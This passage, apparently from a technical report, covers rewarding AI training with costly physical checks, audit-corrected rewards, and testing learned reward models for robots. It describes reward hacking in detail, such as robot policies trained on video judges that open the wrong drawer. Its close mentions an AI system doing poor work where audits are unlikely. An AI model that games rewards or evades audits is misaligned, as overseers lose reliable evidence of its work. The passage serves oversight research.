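Assay errors raise the cost further. If an assay gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, for good and bad designs alike, the gap between the average rewards of two kinds of design shrinks by a fifth. If about half the designs succeed, detecting this smaller gap takes roughly 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many results, which raises the cost from $20 million to $31 million.

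A single reward at the end of a long task also gives little information about what went wrong. If a synthesis has 20 steps and each works 97% of the time, about 46% of runs fail, usually because of one bad step, but the zero reward applies to all 20. This is called the *credit assignment* problem, and a training procedure can solve it only by comparing many runs. Learning is even harder when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is an 82% chance that 200 attempts will all fail, in which case the overseer will have spent $40,000 on results that teach the system almost nothing.

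### Five ways to supply a reward

The most direct option is to base every reward on a measured physical result. The system then can't exploit a gap between a proxy and the real outcome, though it can still exploit measurement errors. This option suits checks that are cheap, quick and non-destructive, such as a robot trial that takes a minute. It also costs less when the system starts out fairly competent, because a system that already succeeds a third of the time may need hundreds of rewards instead of 100,000.

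If checking every physical result costs too much, the overseer can reward only a few and try to learn as much as possible from each. The reward still depends on the outcome, but the training procedure needs a way to select which results are worth checking.

A simulator or a reward model can instead score every attempt, even when there are millions. The Chinese news report *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, an AI agent that looks for superconductors (materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough). The agent screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of processor time and predicted 68,000 superconductors. Researchers have made and confirmed four of them.

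A material can also score well in simulation even if nobody knows how to make it. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, AI models search for new insulating materials for computer chips. The best model found an average of four materials per run that passed the simulation, but the seven models together produced only one with a plausible route for making it. A reward based on the simulation alone would give full credit to materials without such a route.

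An AI system could also be rewarded based on instrument readings taken during the work. For example, an X-ray diffraction pattern can show which crystal has formed in a furnace before anyone tests whether it superconducts. Such readings arrive sooner than the final result and help locate the faulty step, and the LabApprentice system uses them this way in laboratory work. But a run that passes every intermediate check can still fail the final test.

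Measurements also cost something. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) let a learning system choose when to measure its surroundings and trained it to maximise the *costed return*, its rewards minus the cost of its measurements. The system learned about as fast as standard methods and achieved a higher costed return.

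Finally, the overseer can decide not to train on the task. A model trained on other things can still propose repairs or experiments, and people can choose among them and use audits to find out how well they turn out. This makes sense when checks are few and no proxy is trustworthy. Fifty checks that find no failures can rule out a failure rate above about 6%, but a system will rarely learn much from 50 rewards. A system that has never trained on a proxy has also had no chance to learn the proxy's weaknesses.

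### Paying to see the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the system sees its reward after every action, at no cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. At each step, the learning system, or *agent*, chooses an action and decides whether to see the resulting reward for a fixed query cost *c*. The reward counts towards the agent's total even if the agent doesn't see it, just as a patient can recover without a doctor running a test to confirm it. The agent aims to maximise total reward minus total query costs.

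The simplest case is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown, such as three ways of sealing a pipe joint. The best strategy is to query the reward for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query knows no more at the next step and has fewer steps left in which to use any information, so a query that was not worth its cost at one step will not be worth it later.

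Deciding when to stop checking is harder. One more inspection hardly ever changes which sealing method looks best, so an agent that values inspections one at a time will value each at almost nothing and stop too early. The rule that a check is worth making when *p* × *L* exceeds *C* has the same weakness if an overseer applies it to each check separately. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries in a row it would take to change which option the agent thinks is best. The agent keeps querying while that many queries would cost less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it performed more consistently when the query cost changed from 2 to 50.

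Paying for observations also makes the worst-case loss grow faster with the number of jobs, *n*. Suppose two methods differ by Δ in average reward. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, while using the worse one throughout loses *n*Δ. If observations are free, the agent loses only Δ each time it tries the worse method, so it loses about 1/Δ in telling them apart. The worst case is when this equals *n*Δ, which happens when Δ is about 1/√*n*, and the loss is then about √*n*. If each observation costs *c*, telling the methods apart costs about *c*/Δ². The worst Δ becomes (*c*/*n*)^(1/3), and the loss grows as *n*^(2/3). With a hundred times as many jobs, the worst-case loss is therefore about 22 times as large, compared with ten times if observations are free.

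These results imply that an agent should try an option it believes to be inferior only if it also checks the result. A utility that tries a doubtful sealant and never inspects the joint gets a worse joint and no information. The agent also should not spend resources learning about situations that arise whatever it does, such as the starting position in chess, because what it learns cannot change its choices.

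Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, treat what the agent has learned so far as part of its situation, so the agent can plan by simulating what it would do after each possible observation. Exact planning quickly becomes impossible, since three pass-or-fail options and 10,000 steps give on the order of 10²⁴ states by Krueger and colleagues' formula. Schulze and Evans therefore use a search that samples possible futures.

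Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent sees a reward immediately and can ask only about its current action. But an assay that takes three weeks can't provide an immediate reward. Limiting questions to the current action is also often too strict, because a utility can still dig up a joint that its AI system sealed last month.

### When no payment reveals the reward

Some results cannot be observed, however much the overseer would pay at the time, because no instrument is in the right place. Parisi and colleagues proposed the *monitored Markov decision process* for such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action changes the state of an environment and produces a reward. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and penalties and determines whether the agent sees the reward. When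 the reward is hidden, the agent receives the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable", instead of a number.

An unseen reward is different from a reward of zero, which is evidence that the attempt achieved nothing. If a delivery company records all unchecked parcels as successes, or all as failures, its training data no longer shows which rewards were unseen.

A common method of exploration fails under these conditions. Many learning algorithms are *optimistic*: they assume that an untried action is as good as it could be, and correct the assumption when the reward arrives. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one farther away. The agent must press a button to see what the coins are worth, and monitoring carries a penalty. Until it does, an optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. Because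 it never sees that coin's value, it never corrects its assumption and keeps collecting the small coin. To do better, it must first press the button, even though doing so appears only to reduce its reward.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) distinguishes monitored problems from active reinforcement learning, where an agent can always see its reward by accepting a penalty. In a monitored problem, the agent may have to carry a special item or work in an area that has instruments to see its reward. Similarly, if a water utility has leak meters in only some districts, an AI system that never works in those districts will never learn which of its repairs hold.

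What a system learns in metered districts is useful elsewhere only if it also applies there. Earlier work on monitored problems kept a table of estimated rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) replaces the table with a learned model, so the method can handle environments too complex to tabulate. The utility would be using such a model as a proxy in districts without meters. If the pipes there are older, the model's estimates may be wrong, and no reading will reveal the error. The paper calls the problem "hopeless" when rewards are never observable anywhere. In that case, more training cannot help, and the utility has to install a meter.

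### Correcting a cheap reward with audits

An overseer who has a proxy reading for every attempt and audits for a few can combine them in one reward. Let *f* be the proxy's verdict and *Y* the outcome, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let *q* be the audit rate, and let *A* be 1 if the overseer audits the attempt and 0 otherwise. The audit-corrected reward is

*r* = *f* + (*A*/*q*)(*Y* − *f*).

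The system always receives the proxy's verdict, *f*. If the attempt is audited, it also receives a correction for the proxy's error, *Y* − *f*, divided by *q* to account for similar errors in unaudited attempts. Since *A* is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, the average of *A*/*q* is 1, and the average reward is *f* + (*Y* − *f*) = *Y*. The reward is therefore right on average however inaccurate the proxy is, provided that the overseer picks audits at random and knows the audit rate for each attempt. Prediction-powered inference makes the same correction to an average over many results.

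Suppose *q* is 5% and the system produces a false pass, so that *f* is 1 and *Y* is 0. In 95% of cases nobody audits the result and the reward is 1. In the other 5% the reward is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the correct reward for a failure. The variance is 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 19² = 19. More generally, the correction adds a variance of (1 − *q*)/*q* where the proxy is wrong and none where it is right.

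The table applies this to 100,000 attempts at $200 per audit.

| Audit rate | Expected cost of audits | Reward for a false pass when caught | Variance of the reward for a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | −1 | 1 |
| 20% | $4 million | −4 | 4 |
| 10% | $2 million | −9 | 9 |
| 5% | $1 million | −19 | 19 |
| 1% | $200,000 | −99 | 99 |

The proxy still helps because, if it is good, only its mistakes add extra variance. Without it, *f* is always 0, and every success adds extra variance because, at a 5% audit rate, it receives a reward of 20 if audited and 0 otherwise.

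Rewards that are correct on average can still mislead training, because each adjustment depends on one batch. Suppose a batch of 100 attempts contains ten false passes. At a 5% audit rate, the chance that the audits miss all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In most such batches, then, ten failures earn full reward and training strengthens whatever produced them. In the others, usually one of the ten earns −19. Under the simplest training methods, the size of an adjustment is proportional to the reward, so this attempt causes an adjustment 19 times as large as a success does, in the opposite direction. That adjustment discourages every action in the attempt, including the sound ones. The errors would cancel over many batches if the system stayed the same, but each adjustment changes what it does next, and a few large ones can damage skills it already had.

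If the overseer limits the penalty by raising any reward below −1 to −1, a false pass receives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.9 on average, nearly as much as a real success. Larger batches and smaller training updates preserve the average reward but slow the training down. Auditing suspicious attempts more often also preserves the average, as long as the formula uses each attempt's own audit rate, and it keeps the corrections small where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. The overseer could instead retrain the proxy on the audited results and use only its verdict as the reward. The reward is then steady but no longer guaranteed to be right on average. If audits take weeks, this may be the only workable choice, since a penalty for an old attempt would arrive after the system had changed.

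### Robots that learn from a video score

A learned reward can score each step of a task as it happens, which eases both the delay and the credit assignment problem. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a reward model, called VLAC, in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Given two camera images and a written description of the task, VLAC estimates how much further along the task is in the second image than in the first. The estimate is positive if the robot has made progress and negative if it has gone backwards. VLAC also estimates whether the task is finished.

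The researchers needed no physical measurements to label VLAC's training data. They assumed that later images in a video of a successful task show more progress, so they used the time between two images as the label. Reversing the order of the images produced examples of lost progress. Most of the data was video of people, at more than 3,000 hours, and about 1,200 hours was public robot data.

The researchers then used VLAC to train robot arms on four jobs: moving rice into a cooker, unfolding a mat, putting a bowl on a plate and sweeping rubbish off a desk. Success rates rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, so a training run on real hardware can need far fewer than 100,000 outcomes. At $200 a reward, 200 physical checks would have cost only $40,000. But operators had first collected nearly 100 demonstrations by remote control, so the robots did not start from nothing.

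The researchers measured each success rate with ten trials. Without further human help, the final rates were 80%, 80%, 90% and 100%, or 35 successes in 40 trials. These results show a clear improvement, but they are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Adding human demonstrations or resetting the robot to difficult positions raised some scores to 100%. On the rice task, two of the three kinds of help gave lower scores than no help (70% and 80%, against 100%), but ten trials are too few to establish that the help did harm.

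Training was fragile even without rare penalties of −19. Zhai and colleagues report that if a robot went some time without succeeding, the model quickly deteriorated and recovery became nearly impossible. They introduced the human help partly to prevent this.

Using more robots shortened training but did not always reduce the total number of attempts. With eight robots, each needed 64 attempts to reach 80% success on the bowl task, which took about 25 minutes. With two robots, each needed 325 attempts and about two hours. A single robot needed about 147 attempts, the same number as each robot in a group of four, while the eight robots used 512 in total. The researchers attribute the single robot's advantage mainly to its unchanging background. If each attempt had required an expensive physical check, the checks would have cost over three times as much for the eight robots as for the single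 robot.

VLAC can tell success from failure on average. On one set of videos, its progress estimates followed the order of events with a score of 0.89 for successful attempts and 0.44 for failed ones, where 1 is perfect. These scores don't measure how often VLAC passes a failed attempt, and a system trained on its estimates for longer could learn to exploit its errors.

### Experiments as the reward

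Periodic Labs, founded in 2025, plans to train AI with the results of real experiments. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind. Fedus calls the laboratory a "physical reward function" in *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The AI would propose a material and simulate it, robots would make it, and instruments would measure it. The experimental result would override the simulation if the two disagreed.

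Fedus argues that no reward model could replace the laboratory. The early version of ChatGPT learned from human preferences, and its reward did not measure whether an answer was mathematically correct. A model trained on published chemistry would have similar gaps. One of the company's engineers found that reported values for a single physical property spanned many orders of magnitude, and researchers rarely publish failed experiments. Çubuk adds that a measured property such as strength or toughness is hard for a system to "hack".

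The company started with powder synthesis, a cheap kind of experiment in which a robot mixes powders and heats them until they react. Çubuk says the robot needs about as much skill as the one that makes coffee at San Francisco's airport. Even so, at an assumed 100 samples a day, 100,000 rewards would take 1,000 days.

Periodic's results so far fall short of this plan. Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, reported in June that the company had raised $300 million and was said to have paying customers in the semiconductor industry, but had no demonstrated scientific breakthrough. Maini also says it is an open question whether training on superconductors would help with magnets, let alone with more distant problems. If it does not, each new field will need its own expensive supply of rewards.

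Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, in mid-September 2026. According to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the company trained the model further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. Periodic says Neon beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at this task on a benchmark Periodic built, but nobody else has yet confirmed this. A model that reads these patterns well could reduce the work of checking results, because someone has to identify what the furnace produced. But Neon does not show that a model has learned to design better materials by receiving experimental results as reward. In the podcast the article covers, Fedus also said that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than the staff could interpret, so a check at Periodic evidently takes staff time to interpret the measurement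 as well as to make it.

### Verdicts that take decades

a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*, a statement by the venture capital firm that led the company's first funding round, asserts that after predicting a material's properties and making it, "you know definitively whether you were right". Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, gives reasons to doubt that this extends to science in general. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the method behind much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming. Patel, a podcaster, argues that it suits scientific theories badly because their verdicts can take decades or centuries and may remain ambiguous even then.

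Copernicus's model of the planets, published in 1543, was less accurate than Ptolemy's older model, which put the Earth at the centre. A reward for accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's model. Until 1838, no one had measured one decisive sign of the Earth's motion, a slight yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars.

Failed predictions can be just as hard to interpret. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain Mercury's unexpected motion with an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Astronomers had responded in the same way to the same kind of evidence, and no reward available at the time could have distinguished the correct proposal from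 the incorrect one.

These cases are famous partly because they took so long, so they are weak evidence of how often science is this slow. They also concern theories, whereas Periodic is mainly aiming for a measured result. According to Çubuk, the best superconductor at ordinary pressure works up to about 135 kelvin. A sample that worked at 150 kelvin would be a success whatever the explanation.

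But results from a powder laboratory can also be ambiguous, especially when an experiment fails. A sample may fail to superconduct because the idea was wrong, the recipe was wrong or the powder was impure. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that atomic weights are whole numbers. Prout's followers blamed impurities for chlorine's measured weight of 35.5, but more careful measurement gave 35.46, which looked even worse for them. Almost a century passed before chemists understood that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights. A training procedure that gave Prout's idea a zero for each bad measurement would have taught an AI system to drop it long before then.

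It is therefore safer to reward an AI system for making a sample with a measured property than for explaining why the sample has that property. Agreement with existing data is a tempting but unreliable proxy for the quality of an explanation, because Copernicus's theory would have failed that test. Scientists can still ask the system for theories and decide which to pursue, without using those decisions as rewards.

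## Testing a cheap proxy before relying on it

A proxy's measured accuracy may not hold after training, because training changes the cases it has to judge. Suppose a video judge scores 1,000 attempts by a robot, of which 200 succeed, 790 fail in obvious ways, and 10 fail in a way that looks like success on camera. If the judge passes only the 200 successes and those 10 failures, it is right 99% of the time. Training then makes the robot repeat whatever passed. If this eliminates the obvious failures but leaves the ratio of successes to undetected failures unchanged, the robot succeeds in 95.2% of attempts, and the other 4.8% are failures the judge can't detect, up from 1%. Such failures would increase even faster if they were easier to learn than the task.

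In AI research, *reward hacking* means earning reward without achieving the outcome the reward was meant to encourage. It is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". A system can do this without intending to deceive, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well. Selection can have the same effect without training, for instance when protein designers keep only the designs with the best folding scores.

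A low average error on ordinary cases is weak protection. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after training, meaning that the trained system falls far short of the best achievable true reward. An average error weights each behaviour by how often it occurred in the test data, so a badly misjudged behaviour that was rare in those data hardly affects the average, even if training later makes it common.

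### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, they counted a *wrong-object failure*. The reward was the probability of success estimated by Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2026. Robometer based each estimate on the instruction and eight video frames of the attempt.

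Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Five runs used Robometer as the reward. Five control runs used the same starting policy and procedure, but the reward was how far the middle drawer had really opened, which a simulator can measure exactly. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training with the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Only the reward differed, so the reward must have caused the gap. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results.

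Another reward model has the same problem. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained RoboReward-8B, which scores a video from 1 to 5. Training on its scores raised success by 5.9 points but also raised wrong-object failures by 11.6 points.

The researchers then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with a real cabinet that matched the simulated one, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward. Success went from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true reward, so the Robometer policies failed on the wrong drawer more often than they succeeded. There were too few trials to confirm that Robometer raised success, but it clearly led to more wrong-object failures than the true reward did, with a gap of 14.2 points and a 95% interval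 from about 4 to 25 points.

Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how much harm the new failures do. The simulated robot improved if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than opening none. Otherwise, the gain is cancelled once the extra harm from each wrong drawer reaches about 94% of the value of a success (10.2 divided by 10.9). On the physical arm, the break-even point is about 42%.

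### Why the usual checks passed

Developers usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The standard measure of separation is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Robometer's result on the untrained policy was 0.850. But the failures were of two kinds. In 512 attempts there were 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, most of which made little progress. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with a score of 0.914, and from wrong-object failures with a score of only 0.539. The overall figure is an average of these, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

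(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall figure would still have been 0.76. In a second set of runs, which started from a policy with earlier training on learned rewards, Robometer did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes (0.372), yet its overall figure was 0.813.

Robometer could recognise the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", its scores for the same videos fell to almost zero. When they changed it to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

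Success rose because training favours anything that scores above average. The training method balances a higher score against staying close to the original policy. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the score and *β* is the strength of the pull towards the original policy, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When *β* is large, optimisation pressure is weak, and the share of attempts with a given outcome changes by a factor of about

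1 + (*a* − *m*)/*β*,

where *a* is the average score for that outcome and *m* is the average over all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were far above average, so both grew at the expense of the other failures, which averaged only about 0.18. A false pass doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common.

Under strong pressure, the result depends on which outcome gets the very highest scores. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the arm. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer watching the success rate would have noticed this, but under weaker pressure the success rate was rising, so watching it would not have revealed a problem.

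### A test before training

The same reasoning suggests a test that needs only the untrained policy. The overseer collects one batch of attempts from the policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the proposed reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The test took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can add them by hand.

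Each failure is compared with the attempts it could replace, which depend on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the average of all the others. The other task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the right cube, and these failures are compared with successes.

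When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase if the decoy was in that position, but not if the two cubes swapped places or if half the training used a blue decoy, which Robometer could tell apart from the target. All three predictions were right. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the first case and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. Training on true success also eliminated them in the first case.

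The table gives seven of the nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried the test. "Re-rendered" refers to their repair of the reward.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score to compare | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
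| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer, same arrangement | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

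The predictions held in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. This is good evidence for the test, though it comes from one team and two tasks. The test can only assess failures that somebody has thought to label and that the untrained policy already produces. If a particular failure never appears in 512 attempts, its rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the rule of three. Training can also create new behaviour. Reweighting the original drawer attempts by their scores predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the average rise over eight runs was 10.2 points.

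### Repairing the reward

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by removing the wrong drawer's contribution to the score. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the same Robometer. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed.

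Training on the re-rendered reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, similar to the results of training on the true reward. In the stacking task, it raised success from 19% to 82% and left no wrong-cube stacks. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%. When the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the improvement came from putting the objects back.

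Simpler repairs failed. One gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved by more than 1 mm, but 85 of the untrained policy's 88 successes had also moved another drawer that far. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Another repair subtracted the score that Robometer gave when the instruction named the upper drawer, but the resulting scores ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Training more gently only slowed the growth in wrong-object failures.

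Re-rendering requires a simulator, because nobody can put the drawers back in a video of a real room. It also removes only the type of error the researchers had already identified. A small classifier trained on checked outcomes may be a more practical repair for physical work. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts and used its estimate of success as the reward. When they started from their second policy, success rose by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 under Robometer, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Their labels came free from the simulator, but at $200 per physical check, 384 labels would cost about $77,000.

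### Other failures that look like success

A video judge can err in several ways besides missing that the robot picked the wrong object. Lee and colleagues describe three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, on videos of a real arm. It gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper slipped past the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave full marks when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel it should have been lying on. When the researchers asked for a description of the first video, the model's answer described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which is how such a task usually goes but not what happened.

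Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, compared perceived success with true success across 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Robots started with random movements and learned only from a video model's estimates of progress. Perceived success was the highest progress the model reported, and true success was measured from the actual state of the task. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reward, most failed tasks had high perceived success and low true success, the pattern of reward hacking. When tasks failed with the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, both figures were usually low, meaning that the model detected the failure but gave the robot too little guidance to improve. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini.

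The difference came partly from the training data. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 on expert videos without realistic failed attempts, reward hacking increased substantially, because the model rewarded positions that only looked close to the goal. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. False reports of success made up 42% of GPT-5's errors and 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as a latch releasing.

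Models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from 2025, judge robot videos well under familiar conditions. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested judges on 268 attempts from ArmnetBench v0.1. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 93.3%. Chen's own model, RoboJev-27B, reached 95.2%, at a computing cost of about 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts. Its balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% on robots and laboratories absent from its robot training. Chen did not use it as a training reward, so these results don't show how accurate it would remain if a robot model were trained to score well on it.

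### What good proxies can achieve

Proxies have also worked well in some cases. Lee and colleagues trained a physical robot arm with rewards from a person, RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 75% with the person's rewards, 50% with RoboReward's and 10% with Gemini's. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45%, respectively. Twenty trials are too few to show that the person's rewards worked better than RoboReward's, but they are enough to show that RoboReward's worked better than Gemini's on the monkey task. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it.

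This is compatible with the wrong-drawer results. A more accurate reward model usually produces more successes, but its overall accuracy is a poor guide to which failures will also increase. Lee and colleagues reported success rates, which would not show an increase in wrong-object failures.

Making a proxy harder to pass can also improve it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to rewrite the instruction given to a video judge until the judge made fewer false passes on a few expert demonstrations. In one simulated task, where a robot moves a can, the judge passed 26.1% of the clips of unfinished tasks under the original instruction. Under the new instruction it passed none of them, but it recognised only 68.8% of successes, down from 100%. The stricter judge can still be better for training, because a missed success slows learning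 while a false pass rewards the robot for failing. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, training with the stricter judge worked about as well as training with the true reward.

The figure of zero needs some caution because Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same demonstrations they had used to choose the instruction. The failures in those clips were also successful attempts that had not yet finished, so none showed a robot picking up the wrong object. Strictness helps only if false passes score lower than real successes. Robometer's published training recipe counts an attempt as successful when its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the restricted drawer experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures met that threshold but only 73% of successes did, so raising it would have removed many of the real successes.

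Simulators can help too, if developers correct them with real results. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. When they tuned the model only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of 20 interactions that had really failed. When they added the robot's own attempts, including failures, that fell to 1 of 20, and the model still recognised 26 of 30 successes. They then generated ten simulated attempts for each real one, kept those that a strict reward model passed, and trained the robot on them together with its real successes. The success rate on physical tasks such as scooping nuts and wiping a whiteboard rose by 39.2 percentage points in two rounds, and Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to the simulated attempts.

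The evidence supports using proxies for short tasks with a robot arm, where developers can see the true result within minutes and correct the proxy. It is much weaker for outcomes that take weeks to appear. The training runs were also short, so they provide little evidence of what a system would find after much longer optimisation.

### A procedure for testing a proxy

The overseer should begin by listing failures that could look like success. One way to find them is to consider what the proxy cannot capture, such as depth, contact, the identity of an object or anything that happens after the recording ends. A robot that washes cups, for example, might wash the wrong cup, clean only the outside or leave a dirty cup out of the camera's view. The list should also include a category for failures the overseer did not anticipate.

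Next, the overseer runs the untrained system, scores its results and physically checks a random sample of those with high scores. This group contains the false passes, and training will produce more high-scoring results. The overseer also needs a smaller random sample of the remaining results to estimate the overall average score and to find successes that the proxy missed. The check must use evidence that the proxy did not have, so for the cup robot, somebody has to pick up the cup and look inside. Watching the same video again is often not enough, because many videos are unclear even to people. A person who labelled 200 public robot videos for Chen found 65 too ambiguous to classify.

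The overseer should then count false passes separately for each type of failure and compare each type's average score with the average for the results it could replace. If a failure on the list is too rare to appear in the sample, someone can stage it, for instance by putting a dirty cup on the rack to see whether the proxy passes it. If any type of failure scores higher on average than the results it could replace, the overseer has reason to repair the proxy before training starts.

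The overseer should repeat these checks with new results after each round of training, because the increase can be gradual. In the drawer runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. An audit of a few hundred results could easily miss each of these steps. The overseer should therefore compare every new sample with results from the untrained system as well as with the previous sample.

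Finally, the overseer needs a limit at which to withdraw the proxy, set before training so that a rising score does not tempt anyone to relax it. Let *V* be the value of a real success and *L* the loss from a false pass. If a share *f* of passes are false, the average pass is worth (1 − *f*)*V* − *fL*, which is positive only while

*f* < *V*/(*V* + *L*).

If a clean cup is worth $1 and serving a dirty one costs $19, the limit on false passes is 5% of all passes. An overseer who physically checks 150 passes per round could keep the proxy if no more than two are false. A proxy at the 5% limit would meet this standard only about 2% of the time.

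A good proxy can also fail the test by chance. If 1% of its passes are false, it has an 81% chance of passing one round of testing but only a 12% chance of passing ten in a row. After a failed test, the overseer should therefore pause training and check a larger sample. If the false passes in that sample also exceed the limit, the overseer should stop using the proxy as a reward and return to the last version of the system that passed.

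## Designing audits for a system that can adapt to them

The formulas for estimating a failure rate assume that each result would have been the same if nobody had checked it. This may not hold for a contractor who knows which streets the inspector visits, or for an AI system whose training rewarded sound work only where inspectors went. An audit of such a system has to measure failures and also ensure that neither the system nor the company running it gains from poor work or false reports where a check is unlikely.

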